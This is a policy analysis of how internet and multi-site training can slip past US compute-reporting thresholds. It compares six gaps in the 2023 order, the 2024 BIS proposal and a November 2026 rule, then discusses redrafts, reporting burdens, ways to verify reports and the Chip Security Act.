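Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. By that rule, Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, used about 5 × 10²³ operations. Grok 4, from xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Sevilla and Troynikov's figures, or about a thousand times as many, and was the largest run they knew of in October 2025. Newer frontier models have probably widened the gap.

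The computing power used to train models over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, training over the internet would close a thousandfold gap in a little over four years. This assumes that volunteers and small companies can keep finding 20 times more computing power every year. Epoch AI thinks the method is technically feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that its developers will gather enough chips this decade.

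Large companies have the chips, so their main concern is whether model quality holds up. The largest experiment above that directly compared a low-communication method with ordinary training was Google's, on a 5-billion-weight model. It used about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/17,000 of the number used to train Grok 4. The trend in the smaller experiments is encouraging, but they would not have revealed a problem that appears only in very large models.

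A large company would have an easier problem than the Covenant developers did. The penalty depends on the number of groups and not directly on the number of chips, so a company with three or four very large sites could treat each site as one group. With two to four groups, Charles and colleagues measured differences of 0.3 per cent or less for models of 2.4 billion weights and above. The company could also pay for fast fibre and exchange data more often.

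Some training work hardly needs fast links between sites. Developers increasingly use models to generate training data and to attempt tasks whose results guide further training. Many copies of a model can do this separately and send back only their results. Sevilla and Troynikov expect such work to take up much of the capacity of a 10-gigawatt system. The copies still need updated weights regularly, but they can often keep working with slightly outdated ones until the next update arrives.

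## Gaps in the triggers and ways to close them

A company can train a very large model without owning a reportable cluster, and usually without trying to avoid the rules. Six arrangements can make this possible, and companies have ordinary business reasons for using each of them. In most of them, a model-level rule still applies to the developer, which reduces the effect of the gap.

### A smaller cluster used for longer

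None of the three cluster definitions accounts for how long a cluster is used. Under the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal, the owner of 50,500 H100s had nothing to report at 16-bit precision, although a developer could reach 10²⁶ operations on them in 58 days. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can rent 757 H100s at a large site for years without the data centre needing a licence under section 744.24.

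Most owners of smaller clusters lack the money or electricity for bigger ones. For developers who use these clusters, the main drawback is slower training. Training on 50,500 H100s for 58 days takes about 70 million chip-hours, the same as on 101,000 for 29 days, so the rental bill hardly changes but the model is finished a month later. Model-level thresholds still apply in full because they are based on total operations.

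The drafters could have based the threshold on how many operations a cluster can perform in a fixed period, such as 10²⁶ in 180 days. For hardware that a company owns, this is equivalent to a lower capacity threshold of about 16,200 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Counting time makes a difference for rented hardware, because a provider knows how many chip-hours each customer has used.

### Several sites

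The order left out machines in separate data centres. The proposal did not require machines to share a data centre, but its phrase "data center networking" left room to argue that distant sites were still separate. The November rule counts "linked data centers" together if they work as one pool.

Developers use several sites for power and resilience, and the loss of quality is probably small for a company with a few very large ones. Using several sites doesn't affect a model-level trigger, which covers the operations at all of them.

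The 2026 definition of linked sites is a good model for a new reporting rule, but it works poorly for low-communication training. Three sites might each train alone for an hour and then average their results. They send one another copies of the weights, but if each has its own job queue, their operator could argue that they do not balance workloads and so are not linked. A simpler rule would count together all machines that train the same model, however they are connected.

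### Links below the stated speed

A cluster with all its chips in one building can also fall outside a definition if its links are too slow. Under the port test, a large cluster with 200 Gbit/s ports met only the order's definition, and one with 100 Gbit/s ports met neither definition. Link speed does not affect whether the November rule covers a cluster.

An owner may choose slower ports because they are cheaper, because the chips will mostly run finished models, or because each server has many ports. With many ports, the server's total bandwidth is the same, so the developer loses almost nothing. The developer loses more if total bandwidth is low. Low-communication methods reduce the traffic between groups of chips, but the chips inside each group still need a fast network if they share one copy of a large model. The developer's duties under a model-level rule are the same whether total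 bandwidth is high or low.

BIS could have set a low threshold for the combined speed of all of a server's ports. Or it could have dropped the speed test, as it did for individual chips in 2023 after Nvidia had sold Chinese customers versions with slower links.

### Capacity divided among owners, affiliates or providers

Both the order and the proposal define a cluster physically, as a set of connected machines, and require whoever acquires, develops or holds one to report it. Neither explains how this requirement applies when several companies hold parts of the same cluster.

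For example, a parent company might have two subsidiaries that each own 55,000 H100s in the same hall, on the same 400 Gbit/s network. Together the machines have a peak capacity of about 1.09 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, so they form a reportable cluster. But each subsidiary could say it possesses only half of it. The parent is the natural company to report because it controls both halves, but it may own no machines itself. A court would probably have been unsympathetic if no company in the group reported, but it would have had no rule on affiliates to apply.

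Companies often put each data centre, or each batch of chips, in a separate entity so that lenders can take it as security without a claim on the rest of the business. Joint ventures also divide ownership between partners. Dividing ownership in these ways mainly adds legal fees. It does not affect training, because the machines and cables stay where they are.

A developer can also split its rentals among cloud companies. If it rents 35,000 H100s from each of three, it has 105,000 chips but no single cluster that reaches the 10²⁰ threshold. Developers do this when no provider has enough free chips, or to get better prices and a backup. It costs more than dividing ownership on paper, because the sites have to exchange data and each provider has its own software and charges. Under the order and the proposal, each cloud company would have reported only if its own cluster was large enough, and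 its report would not have had to mention the customer.

The November rule handles affiliates well because it looks to the ultimate parent. National Law Review quotes BIS as aiming to prevent avoidance "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

Law firms differ on whether to combine the computing power that unrelated Chinese companies rent from one data centre. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "a" company from a restricted country, which suggests a separate count for each. WilmerHale writes of the access that "companies" receive, which suggests a total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question unresolved and advises operators to document their method.

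The reverse case is a bigger gap. If one Chinese company rents 500 H100s from each of four unrelated data centres, each data centre supplies 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold of 12 million. The customer has almost 32 million TPP in total, about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. The rule adds up sites only if they are linked, and four competing providers normally are not. If the customer connected them for one training job, BIS could argue that they had become linked, but the providers might not know about each other.

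A model-level rule still applies to a developer that splits up its hardware, because the model's total training compute is the same however many companies supplied the chips. To fix the cluster rules, BIS would have to add up the capacity of affiliates and require customers as well as owners to report, since only the customer knows about all of its rentals.

### Sites abroad

The order did not limit its reporting duty to clusters in the United States, but officials would have struggled to enforce it against a foreign company with no American business. The proposal would have covered an American company's foreign branches but probably not its foreign subsidiaries. Under the November rule, BIS learns about some foreign sites, depending on their customers and location. For example, the operator of a site in Norway with 200,000 H100s and only European customers does not have to report it.

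The same rule has the opposite gap within the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule's text does not cover a data centre in Texas that rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company.

Companies build clusters abroad for cheaper power, faster permits, subsidies, or customers whose countries require data to stay within their borders. Training is no slower there, but companies have to deal with export licences and foreign regulation. State laws on models depend on the developer and the model, so they probably apply to an American developer wherever its chips are. They may not apply to a foreign developer that stays out of the American market.

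The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could close the gap for American groups by extending the reporting duty to every entity that a US person controls. For foreign owners, it could make an annual capacity report a condition of exporting the chips. If chips move to new places, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five that now need licences. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

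### Computing outside the main training run

Developers now spend a lot of computing power on generating training data and on reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. They do this because it improves their models, so it adds nothing to what they would spend anyway.

The order and the proposal covered machines used to generate data if they belonged to a large enough cluster, but a developer can spread much of this work over many small clusters. The November rule covers computing power for running models as well as training them, so the computing power a Chinese company uses to generate data counts towards the 12 million TPP.

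This is the one arrangement where a model-level trigger may also fail. Consider a developer who performs these operations:

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Adjusting weights in reinforcement learning | 1 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Generating the attempts | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Using an older model to write training data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

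Only the last total passes 10²⁶. The federal order counted the computing power used to train a model, without listing the stages. The proposal applied to a "training run", so it is unclear whether these stages are one run or several. New York counts fine-tuning and other later training, which clearly includes adjusting the weights and perhaps the attempts too. It is harder to count generating text with an older model as training the new one.

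A better wording would count every operation a developer performs to produce the model, including those that generate attempts and data for it. If the developer uses the same generated data for five models, it should count all the operations used to generate that data toward each model, since dividing the total by five would reward making many models. Data from the public internet would have to be exempt, because the developer cannot know how much computing power other people used to create it.

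### The six gaps compared

The table assumes 16-bit precision and applies the network test to ports.

| Arrangement | 2023 order | 2024 proposal | 2026 rule | Cost to developer | Model trigger | Change of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller cluster for longer | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered up to 12 million TPP | Delay | Applies | Lower threshold; count chip-hours for rentals |
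| Several sites | Not covered | Unclear | Covered if linked | Probably small for a few large sites | Applies | Count all machines that train one model |
| Slower links | Not covered at 100 Gbit/s | Not covered at 100 or 200 Gbit/s | Covered | None if total bandwidth is unchanged | Applies | Add up each server's ports, or drop the test |
| Divided ownership or rental | Unclear for affiliates; rentals from several providers not covered | Same as the order | Affiliates covered; unlinked providers not added up | Legal fees for affiliates; more for several providers | Applies | Add up affiliates; make customers report |
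| Sites abroad | Unclear | Branches covered, subsidiaries probably not | Depends on customers and country | Licences and foreign regulation | Usually applies | Include all entities a US person controls |
| Work outside the main run | Covered only in a large cluster | Covered only in a large cluster | Covered above 12 million TPP | None | Unclear | Count every operation used to produce the model |

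### A possible redraft

One sentence could replace most of the old cluster definition:

> A person must report if it and its affiliates together own, rent or control machines that they use, or could use without major changes, to train one model, and those machines have a combined peak capacity for AI training of at least 1.6 billion TPP. The machines may be at one or more sites anywhere in the world.

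The 1.6 billion TPP threshold is the order's threshold converted at 16 bits, and equals the capacity of about 101,000 H100s. Writing it in TPP settles how to treat precision and sparsity, as long as BIS also adopts the export controls' method of calculating TPP. BIS would need to define "affiliates", probably by majority ownership or the power to direct a company's management. It would also have to say who reports when unrelated companies each own part of a cluster. The best choice is whoever operates the network that joins the parts.

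"Without major changes" is the weakest phrase. An owner of ten separate sites could argue that laying fibre between them would be a major change, and BIS could reply that low-communication training works over their existing connections. The bureau might have to count a company's sites together unless the company explains why they cannot be used together. That would be more intrusive than a speed test, but it would at least put the question to the company, which is the only party that can answer it.

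### What the repairs would cost

**Adding up by owner.** Counting all the chips owned by each corporate group would bring relatively few new companies under the rule, because few own the equivalent of 101,000 H100s. The clearest mistake would be to cover a cloud company with 40 sites of 3,000 H100s each, all serving local businesses and never used together. If the rule covered 30 groups and each spent 333 hours a year on it, the average implied by BIS's estimate for 15 companies, the burden would be about 10,000 hours a year, double what BIS expected in 2024. The true figure might be lower, because large companies already keep inventories of such expensive equipment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulators, also focuses on the legal entity that owns and operates data centres rather than on individual locations.

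**Adding up by job** would cover only hardware that a developer combines to train one model, so the cloud company with 40 small sites would have nothing to report. But the duty to report would arise only once somebody had planned the job, so a test based purely on jobs would lose the early notice that is the main attraction of a cluster rule. It would also nearly duplicate a model rule. Adding up by owner is better for hardware reports, and questions about jobs can be left for the follow-up.

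**Dropping the speed test** would wrongly cover very few companies if the capacity threshold stayed high. Ordinary servers perform so few AI operations that an owner would need roughly a million of them to reach 10²⁰ per second, and the companies that have that many also own large AI clusters. The rule would still need the phrase "for AI training", because without it a Bitcoin mine with a few hundred machines might have to report. Each mining machine performs close to 10¹⁸ simple integer steps per second but cannot train AI models. Dropping the test would also reduce paperwork, since owners would not need to map their networks.

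The effect of lowering a threshold depends on how far it falls. Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed an international agreement that would ban training models with more than 10²⁴ operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (two standard servers). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that distributed training can undercut cluster thresholds based on computing power alone, and recommends adding a threshold for the chips' memory.

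Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take five years to reach 10²⁴ operations and 500 years to reach 10²⁶. Requiring clusters of that size to register makes sense only as a way to find many small clusters that work together. The requirement would cover universities, hospitals, banks and start-ups, almost none of which are doing anything of interest to BIS. If only 1 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales count were in clusters averaging 32 chips, there would be about 6,300 such clusters. At 333 hours each, their reports would take 2.1 million hours a year, though a two-hour form would reduce that to about 12,600 hours.

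The burden may be acceptable for a treaty that bans certain training, because a few hidden clusters could defeat the ban, but it is hard to justify for a US survey of industrial capacity. A threshold of 10¹⁹ operations per second, about 10,100 H100s at 16 bits, would be more reasonable. A cluster of that size needs 289 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so few developers would train a model that large on a smaller one. BIS could ask owners of clusters between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second only for their name, location and number of chips.

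**Reports from cloud providers.** Heim and colleagues argue that providers can use billing information and basic technical data, which they mostly already have, to estimate how much computing power a customer has used and whether the work was training. They would extend record-keeping to American customers whose use reaches the scale of the largest models. They would also treat a company's use of its own machines as customer use, so that a developer could not avoid the rules by owning its data centre.

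The number of customers that providers would have to report depends on the threshold. If it were 7 million H100-hours in a year, a tenth of what a run of 10²⁶ operations takes, providers would report everyone who rented about 800 or more H100s full time, including drug companies and firms that only run finished models. Providers could exclude some of these customers by classifying their workloads. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering review, cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 large customers would misclassify about 50, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

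A customer that divides its work among providers can also stay below the reporting level at each one. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which each provider would count chip-hours and issue warnings as a customer approached the threshold. To detect a customer that divided its work, officials would have to combine the providers' counts, which means collecting more information about ordinary customers. Asking each customer for its total would be cheaper, and officials could then check a sample of the totals against the providers' records.

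**Periodic updating.** Ansari points out that the computing power used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, while the European Union's threshold stays fixed until officials change it. The EU's AI Act allows changes but has no formula for them. An automatic increase would keep the number of reporting companies stable, but it would exempt clusters that are just as capable as before. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations per second can train a model that requires 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, regardless of how large other companies' clusters become.

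BIS could instead require reports from the 20 largest owners, but a company would not know its rank without seeing confidential information about the others. An annual review of the threshold, with published reasons, seems best. The main drawback is that companies near the threshold have to recalculate whenever BIS changes it. BIS has little reason to raise the 16-bit threshold soon, because only eight owners were above it in the June 2026 American data.

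### Whether the thresholds are worth repairing

Critics object to the proposal's use of computing thresholds, as Omaar (2024) did in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a submission for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. A capacity threshold covers owners who train nothing and misses a small cluster that runs a dangerous model somebody else trained. Each fix also makes the rule broader or vaguer. If distributed training keeps improving, BIS could lower the threshold repeatedly and still miss some groups of small clusters, while collecting reports from thousands of harmless owners. In five of the six arrangements, a model-level rule covers the developer anyway.

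That argument is persuasive against very low thresholds. It is much weaker against counting affiliates together, using TPP or dropping the speed test, because these changes mostly affect companies that were already close to reporting. They would remove disputes about wording and take perhaps a few thousand hours a year.

Model rules also depend on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari found that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. When a developer leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning or generating data, a hardware report may be the only sign that its total is too low. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited resistance to cyberattacks and misuse as reasons for its proposal, and these concerns apply to the sites where companies store and run models as well as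 to training.

The reply succeeds only if someone checks the reports against other information. Reports that officials just file away would add little to what Epoch AI already publishes about the largest sites.

### Checking the reports

Officials could compare reports with four kinds of outside evidence. None is enough alone.

**Chip sales** are the best guide to totals. If a company reports 60,000 H100s and suppliers' invoices show 90,000, officials can ask about the other 30,000. Sales records also cover more hardware than surveys of buildings do. Epoch AI's table of sites accounted for about a quarter of the chips sold. But an invoice may list a server maker or a leasing company instead of the final owner, and chips can move after the sale or sit in a warehouse. Google's own AI chips may never appear in a sales record if Google keeps them.

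Electricity companies already measure **power use**. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 101,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide. In May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review. Ten megawatts can power about 7,000 H100s.

Power use becomes less informative for smaller systems. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is as much as a large supermarket can use. A meter also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. Data centres with their own gas turbines may draw little from the grid, so officials would need fuel records too.

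**Satellite images** show new buildings, substations and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect the heat. They are good for finding large unreported sites. They don't show which chips are inside, who owns them or how they are networked, and they can easily miss a few hundred servers in an existing warehouse.

**Cloud records** are the only one of the four that can link hardware to a customer and a time period. They omit hardware that developers own themselves, unless the law treats internal use as a sale, and each provider sees only its own part of a divided job. Heim and colleagues add that providers cannot currently verify details such as the type of training data without direct access to the customer's code and data.

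The checks work better in combination. A company might report 60,000 H100s, which should need about 84 megawatts, at a site where satellite images show cooling for 200. The extra cooling could be for future expansion or for another 83,000 H100s. The electricity meter would show whether the site was using the extra power. If it was, sales records might show what the company had bought, and an inspector could count the servers. Officials could also inspect a few sites at random, so that an owner could not count on a plausible report to avoid inspection.

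Chips could eventually record the operations they perform. The H100 already has counters for this, but its maker designed them for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough, so such counters will not help a reporting rule in the near future.

### The Chip Security Act

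Congress is close to requiring a different check, one on the location of exported chips. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in 2026, and the Senate added a version to its annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package before the act could become law, as it has done every year for half a century.

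The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware, or periodic audits at the buyer's site, and it would have to help show whether a chip had been illegally diverted. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner with notice could move chips before the auditors came. Her criticism is fair, though Commerce could choose unannounced audits under that wording.

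One likely way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a signal from a server in a known place. At the speed of light in fibre, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* judged this the most practical method when physical inspections follow up suspicious results. It called the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and warned of significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. Nvidia had earlier joined an industry group in calling chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. By December, Nvidia had announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits.

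Location checks would help officials test sales records and find diverted chips, but they would not reveal who was using a chip remotely. A chip in Malaysia returns the same signal whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing. Eastland reports that the defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. If Congress passes these provisions, they may settle some of the doubts about BIS's authority for the November rule. The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement applies only to chips that go abroad, so even after that act becomes law, BIS will have no equivalent check on clusters in the United States.
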